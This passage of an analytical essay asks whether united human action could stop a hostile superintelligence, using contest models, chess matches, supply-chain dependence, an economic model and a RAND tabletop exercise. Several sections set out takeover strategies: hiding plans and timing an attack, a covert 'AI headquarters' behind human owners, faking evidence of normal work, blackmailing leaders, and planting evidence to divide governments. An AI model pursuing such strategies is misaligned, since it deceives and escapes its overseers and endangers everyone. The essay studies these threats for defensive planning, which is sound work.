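Nobody knows what R would be, so it makes sense to average over the possibilities. If the three values in the table are equally likely, unity is worth about 11 points on average, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the R = 2 case. If R = 2 has only a 5 percent chance and the other two values split the rest equally, the average falls to about 3 points. Two people who accept the same model could therefore still disagree about how much unity matters, because one thinks a contest between near-equals is a real possibility and the other thinks it very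 unlikely.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes R as given, but an AI that can keep its plans secret has some choice about when the contest starts. If it waits until people have only a 1 percent chance, it attacks a divided world at R = 10 and a united one at R = 20, so unity delays the attack without improving people's chances. Secrecy can also make human strength irrelevant, since people can't fight an enemy they don't know about.

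If one new weapon could take the AI from R = 2 to R = 100 within a week, there may never be a contest at the values in between, and people might plan for a fight at R = 2 that never happens. This possibility is a reason to give near-equality less weight in the average, though it doesn't show that the AI would skip that stage.

The formula may also understate what unity can do, because it counts unity only as added strength, and unity might make possible a plan that was impossible before. If a plan had a 30 percent chance of stopping any AI, however strong, but failed if a single government refused to join, unity would be worth about 30 percentage points even at R = 100. We can't learn from a contest function whether such a plan exists.

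### If the difference matters instead of the ratio

Hirshleifer's paper proposes another contest function, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k measures how much each extra unit of resources matters. If a divided humanity has a strength of 1 and a united humanity has a strength of 2, setting k ≈ 1.39 makes this comparable with the illustration, because a divided humanity again has a 20 percent chance when R = 2.

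The two formulas then agree when the sides are close. At R = 2, unity again raises the human chance from 20 to 50 percent, and the largest possible gain is still 33 points. But at R = 10, people's chance is about 1 in 262,000 if divided and 1 in 66,000 if united. That gain is about a thousandth of a percentage point, compared with nearly 3 points under Tullock's formula. At R = 100, the human chance has 59 zeros after the decimal point even with unity. The average gain over the three equally likely cases falls only from 11 points to 10, because nearly all of it came from R = 2.

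The formulas disagree because they treat luck differently. In Tullock's, luck in effect multiplies a side's strength, so a small force can occasionally fight like one many times its size. In Hirshleifer's, luck adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't grow with the size of the forces, so a big enough gap between them outweighs it. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, think the second kind of luck may be as plausible as the first, depending on the application.

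Hirshleifer expects the ratio of the two sides' forces to matter under idealised conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expects the difference between their forces to matter where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A conflict with an AI would presumably involve poor information, and people would have places to hide, at least at first. But an AI doesn't get tired, so it isn't obvious which formula fits better.

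The difference formula also gives a side that makes no effort some chance of winning. In the example, people who didn't resist an AI with R = 2 would still have a 6 percent chance. Hirshleifer suggests reading this as a share of the prize, since finding and seizing everything takes effort even for an unopposed conqueror. That makes sense for a medieval army collecting tribute, but it is less reassuring if an AI has the resources to be thorough.

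### More power than everyone else combined?

Kokotajlo describes a simpler standard, which he has heard from Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and others and thinks is wrong. In his paraphrase, nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. A would-be conqueror must therefore start with a great deal of power, as a large country does, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI could grow that fast if it improved itself explosively in one place, but on this view the improvement is more likely to be spread widely.

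In the illustration, the standard means that an AI can win only if R is greater than U. That would be exactly right if people were united and the stronger side always won, but it is only a rough guide if luck plays a part. For example, an AI with R = 3 is stronger than a united humanity with U = 2, but people would still have a 31 percent chance of beating it.

The standard is much less plausible for a divided world. An AI with R = 1.5 is weaker than a united humanity, but it would beat a divided one 69 percent of the time. Kokotajlo's main counterexamples are the Spanish conquests, in which a few hundred soldiers overcame empires. An AI that gained the strength of each bloc it beat, as in the earlier example, might not meet the standard until the end of a war.

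One defense of the standard is that people would unite once they saw what was happening, as countries have sometimes done against a common enemy. But the standard then depends on unity, because an AI might need much less than the combined strength of humanity if people couldn't be relied on to unite in time.

Part of the dispute may also be about the word "power". If it means money, factories and soldiers, then some conquerors had less of it than the people they conquered. If it also includes skill at using these things, the standard is easier to defend but harder to check, because we would have to know how much material advantage a given amount of skill can overcome.

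### Crowds against champions

We can learn a little about this from games, because we can measure skill well and change the number of players or pieces. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Microsoft (1999), the organiser, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. They had 24 hours to vote on each move, with public advice from four strong players aged 14 to 19. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, when 51 percent of the voters chose to resign.

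The crowd still did far better than most of its members could have done alone. Nielsen writes in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the game turned decisively in his favour only after move 51. Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the best ideas from the public forum and grandmasters, and organised them into a published tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the crowd always played the move she recommended.

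An earlier crowd, organised in a very different way, had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov. Kasparov was the stronger opponent, so the contrast suggests organisation made a large difference. But these were only two games, with different participants, and both sides in the Kasparov game used chess programs. Kasparov also had an advantage because he could read the crowd's discussions.

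It's unclear how much the size of the crowd helped. One commenter on Nielsen's essay argues that the crowd's strength came from a few very good players, and that the other voters did little harm because their bad votes were spread over many moves. On one turn, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. If the commenter is right, Krush and a few grandmasters might have done just as well without the other 58,000 people.

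In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, drew in 32 moves against a crowd of 143,000 that had help from five coaches, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. They played a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so memorised openings were less useful. The crowd nearly lost a piece on move 5, when the losing move got 35 percent of the vote and came within 700 votes of being chosen. After the opening, Carlsen said, the crowd never gave him a chance. The website that hosted the game had predicted a clear win for Carlsen, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025).

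Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. In these games and those above, crowds lost four times and drew once against current or former world champions. So tens of thousands of people can roughly match one person who is somewhat better than their best members, if they are well organised and have plenty of time. We can't infer that they could match an opponent as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above an ordinary player.

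A draw was also a good result for the crowd. In a conflict with an AI, holding out would be a good result only if delay favored the humans.

### Extra pieces against a stronger player

Another kind of chess match is closer to the situation people would face at the start, because the weaker player has more to fight with. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Its developers run versions that start without one of their pieces, a handicap called "odds".

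The handicap that the chess program Leela Chess Zero can overcome has grown quickly. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which the program played without a knight against two grandmasters whose ratings were almost equal. In March 2024 David Navara beat it by six wins to two, with two draws. By December the developers had trained a version specifically to play with a piece missing, and Awonder Liang won one game against it, lost six and drew seven.

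Even the best players in the world now lose fast games to the chess program Leela when they start with an extra piece. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, playing with an extra knight, three minutes per game and two extra seconds per move, won one game, drew two and lost 13. With an extra rook, he lost by 9.5 points to 4.5. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run these versions of the program, explains that it avoids even exchanges of pieces because being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four. It also keeps the position complicated, so that its opponent has more chances to go wrong.

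But skill doesn't make up for every disadvantage. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played many games against the program with ten minutes per game and three extra seconds per move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives results that work out to a score for Benjamin of about 10 percent with an extra knight, 28 percent with an extra rook and 94 percent with an extra queen, counting a draw as half a win. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, a player without a queen still has 30 points of material against 39. So having less than a third more material was enough for Benjamin to beat a vastly better player nearly every time.

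These results can be read as a rough contest function. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) values a knight handicap at about 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, where 1 is the value of a particular pawn at the start of the game. Going from a knight to a rook added one unit and multiplied Benjamin's odds of scoring by a little over 3. Going from a rook to a queen multiplied them by about 2.5 per unit. Hirshleifer's difference formula predicts the same multiplier for each unit, so it fits fairly well. This is weak evidence because there are only three points, the handicap values are estimates, and the program used different settings for different handicaps.

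Thinking time mattered about as much as material. With an extra knight and ten-minute games, Benjamin won one game, drew 14 and lost 62. In January 2025 he played eight games with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while the program still moved in a second or two. He won two, drew five and lost one, according to Kaufman, whom Blass quotes later in the same forum thread. Roughly seven times as much time raised his score from 10 percent to 56 percent.

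The weaker player can still lose when given more time to think. In the Jerusalem event, strong players with an extra rook had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and won only five of 31 games, with eight draws. None of them was a grandmaster. The developers estimate that a player would need a rating of about 2400, typical of an international master (the title below grandmaster), for an even match at this speed. Nobody won a game with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

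Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the latest results, from March 2026, when the program gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast-chess players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. He had a losing record on his first day, and people facing a superintelligence might not get the chance to recover from early losses.

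These matches suggest that people can beat a much better player if they have a large enough material advantage and enough time to think. At the start of a conflict with a new AI, humanity's advantage in resources would be far larger than a queen. But a chess program has to play with the pieces it is given, whereas an AI could steal resources, buy them or persuade people to hand them over. Each game also had only one human player, so the matches test what extra strength is worth, but not whether many people can combine theirs. A closer comparison would give an extra knight and a day for each move to an organised crowd that votes on its moves. Benjamin came out ahead with an extra knight and an hour per game, so the crowd would probably win, provided the program couldn't recruit any of the voters.

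## Could people together withhold what an early superintelligence needs?

A new superintelligence would at first depend on people for nearly everything it needed to run. People might be able to stop it, or at least bargain with it, if enough of them refused to supply it before it became self-sufficient.

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra, gives a strict test of self-sufficiency, which is whether AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides keeping everything running, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. An AI that knows how to run a power station would still need robots there to do the physical work.

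Even very pessimistic writers accept that an early superintelligence would need what people have built. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use people's computers, machines and laboratories until it is "completely self-sufficient". AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. Writers disagree about how long this dependence would last and whether people could take advantage of it.

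### What it would run on

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data don't cover every chip, but they suggest that the boards of these companies could turn off most of the computers an AI might run on. These companies might not have built the AI, since most leading developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An AI could put off building its own data centres for as long as it could use theirs.

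Control of electricity is more scattered, since it is split among utilities and governments in every country, and some data centres have their own generators. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a country's electricity generation would take about four years to double even after AI could do all human work. An AI would need only enough electricity for its own machines, so it might have less trouble getting new supply than repairing the power lines and generators it already used.

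Advanced chips come from the fewest suppliers. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses Taiwan's TSMC as the main bottleneck in making AI chips. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know how to adjust a particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

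The blogger dnhkng is more confident. He thinks a superintelligence would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. He cites the monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits and the $20 billion to $40 billion cost of a new factory. But that cost is a poor guide to how long an AI with plenty of money and labour would take to build one.

How quickly a cut-off works also depends on what is withheld. An AI would stop at once without electricity, but without new chips it could keep running on its old ones, perhaps for years, and would only stop growing. People could most easily agree to withhold chips, because so few of them supply chips, but doing so would take the longest to weaken the AI.

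A great many people do the repairs and other physical work that AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's systems takes tens of millions of workers, and Lee agrees. Lee expects the number to fall slowly because the remaining human tasks are spread all over the world. If an AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, and robots do 99 percent of the mining, someone still has to be there to do the other 1 percent.

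Robots are the obvious replacement for human workers, but few suitable ones exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The supply of certain precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 a year, though suppliers could expand. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 20 enormous factories, about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

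Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If an AI needed 30 million robots to replace 30 million workers, making them would take three years even at 10 million a year. A robot that worked day and night might replace several people, which would shorten that time. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run everything, and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots.

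### How long might the dependence last?

Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots built more robots, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. An economy that can manufacture its own workers can put most of its output into making more factories and robots. The tables imply that it could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

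This calculation uses American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, so in those respects it is cautious. But it assumes from the start that AI can do every kind of physical work, which is much of what Lee doubts. Binder answers that a few missing tasks would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is a good answer if the workers are willing, but in a boycott they could stop all production.

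The annual doubling also applies to an economy that is already fully automated. Binder expects the build-up to be slower, with total output taking several years to double.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks or even every few hours, since grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. The comparison shows only that such speeds aren't impossible. In his account of the early stages, though, a superintelligence would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, watching them through their phones and telling them where each part goes, while it converted car factories to make robots.

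Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He argues from his experience with delivery robots, which are simpler machines. He saw them working well on a university campus in about 2020, and six years later they still weren't everywhere. Cotra expects smarter AI to remove most of the difficulty, because she thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware.

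These forecasts start from 2026, but the time available for a boycott starts when a superintelligence appears. If superintelligence is nine years away and self-sufficiency ten, people would have one year. A later post in Planned Obsolescence suggests the gap could be fairly short. It predicts that once AIs do AI research better without people, taking over the production of chips and power would mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, guesses that building the necessary robots and chip factories might take around a year. Nobody has good evidence for such a short time, but how slowly people build things doesn't rule it out.

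### How many people have to refuse?

Breaking a boycott is profitable. If every other country refuses to sell electricity to an AI, the last one can charge almost anything for it, and an AI that designs medicines and weapons has a lot to offer in return. Binder describes the same temptation for governments that might want to ban automation. A state that banned the robots would lose them to its neighbors, and if America and China both gave them up, some other country would allow them because it could get rich by doing so.

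Growth makes a single defector more dangerous. Suppose countries with 95 percent of the world's industry join the boycott, and the remaining 5 percent keeps supplying the AI. If the AI's industry started at that 5 percent and doubled every year, it would match the world's current industry in a little over four years. Binder's slower early stages would give the boycotters more time, but that would help only if they did more than wait.

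Defectors matter less when they can't supply what the AI needs. A country with plenty of coal and no chip factories can offer power but not new chips, so an agreement between the few companies that make chips and their governments might be enough to stop the supply. The agreement would not recover chips already sold. Kokotajlo thinks governments could track where chips are and whether they are switched on. He says they wouldn't have to find every chip, only such a large majority that any secret data centre would be small by comparison.

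Needing many workers also makes an AI vulnerable. Suppose one in a thousand of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people would work for it despite a boycott. That would give it 5 million workers. The boycott would still succeed if the AI needed 30 million, but it would fail if automation had reduced the number to 10,000. Cotra makes this point about takeover in general, saying that a few willing or coerced helpers become very important once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people. So the less labour the AI needs, the more united people must be. The example is too generous to the AI, which would also need its helpers to have the right skills and be in the right places.

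A boycott would hurt people too. The same data centres might be running hospitals, banks and farms, and governments would find them harder to turn off the longer people relied on them. In principle, governments could shut down only the dangerous system, but they might not know which one it was or whether others were helping it.

### Could it find somewhere safe?

Karnofsky doubts that people could cut off a large population of hostile AIs for long. In Cold Takes, he describes how they might set up an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could own it on paper, so the authorities might see only a business renting computers and making money. The AIs could also take over a company's server farm from the inside and fake evidence that they were still doing the company's work.

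A headquarters might also survive being discovered. Karnofsky suggests that it could acquire enough weapons and human supporters that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs could spread themselves across several sites or hide underground. They could also undermine a boycott by blackmailing the political leaders and company bosses whose decisions it depends on.

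He thinks a fairly modest property could house a huge population of AIs. We can roughly check this using his figure of 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15, enough for ten copies, and draws about 700 watts. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and 70 megawatts, within the range of a single large data centre. His 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 21 gigawatts before cooling, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips and better software would reduce these requirements, but a million copies still seem much easier to hide than 300 million.

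A million AIs might be plenty if they are superintelligent, but they would still need spare parts, fuel and eventually new chips from outside. According to the forum post that guesses at a one-year build-up, the robot economy would also have to grow to about the size of the world's, and hiding it could be difficult. A safe headquarters gives the AIs more time, but whether that is enough depends on whether their suppliers know they are supplying AIs.

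A partial boycott could even help an escaped AI. Karnofsky considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs and leaves most of its computers free for other things. A single AI that escaped could rent or hack the spare computers and multiply with little competition. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". To prevent this, people would have to control who used the computers, as well as refusing to run AI on them.

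### What if nobody knows there is anything to boycott?

An AI might not need to hide in a bunker if it behaved well, as in the plan Karnofsky suggested. People might then automate the mines, power stations and chip factories for it, because doing so would make them rich. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. By the time the AI did anything hostile, it would no longer need people to supply it.

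People's willingness to join a boycott wouldn't help here, because no one would call for one. Sharing information might help a little if the AI bought odd combinations of equipment or pushed for automation where it made little commercial sense. But most of the preparation would be ordinary business, so it wouldn't look suspicious.

People could instead agree in advance to keep themselves necessary. For example, governments might require every advanced chip factory to depend on human crews, or limit how many robots could work without human supervision. They could adopt such rules without suspecting any particular AI. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs each year, so that governments would at least know how much bargaining power they had left. She expects a confusing period in which a few people still work in parts of the chain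 and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

Unity would probably matter most in this sort of agreement, but the agreement would be hard to keep. A country that broke it would grow faster than the others while the danger was still hypothetical, and with output doubling every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The agreement would also have to last until people had some other protection, because a patient AI could wait for it to lapse.

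People could also be necessary without being in control, just as the people under human rulers have always been. Planned Obsolescence considers it plausible that AIs could take over and stay in charge while still relying on people for important physical jobs.

### Would an AI that needed people treat them well?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses a simple economic model to argue that human unity might make a difference. The superintelligence in the model doesn't care about human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, but people own the zinc it needs, so it must buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson considers four cases, with people weaker in each one than in the last.

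In the starting case, people can punish the AI. If it steals, they can take back the zinc and also fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. The AI would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it trades if it believes the threat. It will believe the threat if people would be better off punishing the theft than putting up with it.

Thompson treats humanity as a single player, which hides how much this case depends on unity. Suppose the AI's theft takes 10 units from each of ten countries, and punishing the AI uses up 40 units, whoever does it. Together the countries would give up 40 to avoid losing 100, so their threat is credible. But a country acting alone would have to give up 40 to save 10, so none would do it. The AI could then steal from all ten, even though any one of them is strong enough to punish it. The countries would also have to notice the theft,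 which the model assumes they do.

Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but there are other AIs just as strong nearby. People can't stop it from stealing, but they can move some of their production to a rival's territory, where they expect to lose less. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking only part of the zinc. Let S be what it gains in a year by taking everything, T what it gains by skimming, and s what it can take each year after people have left. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be its patience, so that a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now. The AI does better by skimming if

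δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI would skim only if δ is at least two thirds. An AI that values next year at 90 percent of this year would skim, but one that values it at 50 percent would take everything.

People don't need to be united for this protection to work, because each family or company has its own reason to leave. But they need somewhere to go, and the protection fails if they can't move or if the AIs agree not to compete. There are also other reasons to doubt that rival superintelligences would be good for people.

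In Thompson's third case, the AI has no rivals and people are trapped. It can tax them, leaving just enough that they want to keep producing. The same inequality applies, except that s is low because people who have lost everything don't bother to make much zinc. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, but warns that a powerful AI given only short-term goals, as some propose for safety, would take everything at once.

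In this case the AI has taken over and people make no choices, so unity can't improve their position. They depend entirely on the AI's patience and its need for what they produce. Thompson accepts that the result could be slavery, but argues that a patient owner would still give its slaves food, medical care and education if that made them more productive.

Finally, Thompson supposes that the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to preserve people's future output. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance. It will pay if β ≥ I/E, where E is its gain from trade, I is its gain from ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β is how patient it is in waiting for delivery. If trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8. A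 less patient AI leaves people alone at subsistence level.

This is the closest the model comes to a boycott, but a real one would be harder. People in the model hold back without having to agree on anything, because nobody wants to produce a surplus that the AI will steal, and the AI in this case can't threaten them. But an AI strong enough to take all the zinc could presumably also force people to make more, as Thompson allows when discussing slavery. People who held back could then be killed. If only a few refused, the AI could make an example of them and keep the rest working, but if nearly everyone refused, it could punish them only by destroying the output it wanted. Unity would therefore matter a great deal, though it would be very hard to maintain.

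Thompson also says that people do worse in each successive case. But by the model's own payoffs, people who trade on credit do as well as people who could punish the AI, and better than people who pay the tax. It seems odd that people gain from facing an AI with no stake in their future, which suggests to me that the model is missing something important, probably the threats.

All four cases assume that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at everything might leave the zinc to them and spend its time on harder problems. But people also use land, energy and food. Planned Obsolescence describes a stage it calls "supremacy", when removing people from production would increase output because they would no longer be worth the trouble of dealing with or the cost of feeding.

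At that stage, the AI's patience no longer protects people. Suppose the AI that gets 40 a year by taxing people could pay 100 once to replace them with robots and get 60 a year instead, starting immediately. The extra 20 a year is worth 20/(1 − δ) to it in total, and the AI replaces people if that is more than 100. It is about 67 when δ is 0.7, so the AI keeps taxing them, but 200 when δ is 0.9, so it replaces them.

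Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to people's resources, and suggests that people could offer it something in return for doing less damage. It is hard to see what they could offer. They would have to make the bargain earlier, while the AI still needed them, and then rely on it to keep its side after it stopped needing them.

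## Could governments act together before the advantage becomes decisive?

People might cut off an AI's supplies, shut down its data centres or attack it directly, but they would have to do so before its advantage became decisive. Whether they could act in time would depend on how fast the AI's lead grew and how long people took to detect the threat, work out who or what was behind it, agree on a response and carry it out.

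Suppose people could first recognise the threat when the AI still had to become about a thousand times stronger to gain a decisive advantage, which takes about ten doublings. Suppose also that united governments would need 25 days to respond and divided ones 60. If the AI's strength doubles every month, governments have about 300 days, so even divided ones can respond in time. If it doubles every day, they have only ten days, which is too few even for united governments. Unity changes the result only if the doubling time is between two and a half and six days.

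That range is narrow because the example assumes that divided governments eventually agree to act. If they would argue forever, or fight each other instead, unity decides the outcome whenever the AI takes more than two and a half days to double. So a slow takeoff makes unity less important if rivalry only delays agreement, but not if it prevents agreement altogether.

### How fast might the AI's lead grow?

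Progress might speed up sharply once AI systems could do AI research without people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think such systems might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

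Whether governments could act together in time depends heavily on whether takeoff lasts months or years. If it lasted three months, they would have to rely on the plans and contacts they already had. If it lasted three years, they could make new contacts, negotiate new plans, and try again if the first attempt failed.

Progress may also be uneven. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that computation by a factor of 7.2, so one idea was worth nearly two years of average progress. If an AI found an idea like that during a crisis, governments might have much less time than they thought.

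The time governments have to act could be shorter than the takeoff if the AI hid its abilities, or longer if the AI still needed human suppliers afterwards. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a loss of control that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost, from a permanent one. It recommends wide-reaching emergency plans that governments could easily put into effect. These plans would mainly help governments respond faster.

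### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players rehearsed part of a government's response by acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the US president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, in a world otherwise much like the real one.

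Of the 50 players, seven were current or former principals (very senior officials), ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. Reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. The players had to advise the president without being told who was responsible.

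The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew what they wanted.

Players in every run discussed who was most likely behind the attack, because the answer determined what they wanted to do. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise to head off Chinese moves in places like the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They didn't think the United States could prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

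Rivalry could therefore cause distrust as well as delay. If the United States spent the first week moving forces towards Taiwan, it would then have to ask China for help just after preparing to fight it. Chinese officials facing similar attacks would have their own reasons to suspect the United States. An AI that understood this could plant evidence against either country, or keep quiet and let each blame the other.

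Sharing information might have helped in the first turn, because governments could have discovered early that the attacks were hitting everyone. This wouldn't have proved China innocent, since a country might attack some of its own systems to hide its role. But it would have given the Americans a reason to wait before mobilising, and waiting might have been enough.

The players also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Governments could start on these at once without agreeing to act together, although isolating American data centres would do little about copies of the AI in other countries.

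By the second turn, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines on a large scale, and players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise a response. Players in all four runs now considered cooperation with China vital and wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand. But they still distrusted China and other countries enough to want ways to deter them from exploiting the crisis.

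The players' pessimism is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND's designers had decided that the AI had already spread around the world. The players might have been much more hopeful about an AI that had reached only three data centres.

The exercise also doesn't show how China would have behaved, because every player was advising the American president. It doesn't show whether acting sooner would have helped either, because RAND had written both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn could not stop the AI from spreading by the second. Nobody played the AI, which didn't communicate or try to divide its opponents. RAND recorded only a discussion, and people who calmly recommend working with a rival in a two-hour meeting might not do it after real deaths, with angry voters and generals to answer to.

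The exercise does show fairly well that experienced people see a conflict between the two responses. The conflict came up in all four runs, even though the groups differed. RAND has suggested that players in future runs might be able to attribute the attack quickly. If they still hesitated to work with China, that would suggest that the problem was distrust and not just uncertainty about who was to blame.

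### What could one country do as a last resort?

In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month after the report came out, one of its co-authors examined three extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The paper assumes that an AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It also assumes that the AI can keep going without human maintainers, so cutting off human labour would presumably be useless by then.

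One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield much of the equipment, and nobody could know beforehand how much damage the pulse would do. The attack would also cripple power and communications that people need to survive. Other nuclear powers might well mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

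Unity would help with only one of those problems. If governments had agreed on the attack beforehand, they would be much less likely to retaliate, but the buildings would still shield the AI's computers and people would still lose their electricity.

Another option is to shut down the internet, either by disabling the systems that direct traffic or by physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. Many of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States, so an American president couldn't just order them to stop, and international agreement would make a shutdown easier. But Vermeer warns that a clever AI might route its messages some other way, and that physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible because it has so many redundant connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove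 it without using the internet.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs. Some might spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while others might find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs have a better chance than the other two options, though nobody has built them for this purpose. They could run on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But a program independent enough to beat the rogue AI might be hard to control, and restricting it might make it too weak to win. Countries could pool their data centres to run such programs, but they would still face this control problem.

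Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that even using them together might not be enough. This doesn't rule out effective joint action by governments, because Vermeer chose options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to individual data centres, which could add up to a global response if enough governments took them at once.

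Vermeer also argues that governments that had already planned together could respond quickly at local, regional and national level, and might not need a single drastic act by one country. Vermeer doesn't assess whether this would defeat the AI. A coordinated response seems more promising against an AI running in a few hundred known data centres than against one running on millions of ordinary computers.

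### How close were governments to this in late 2026?

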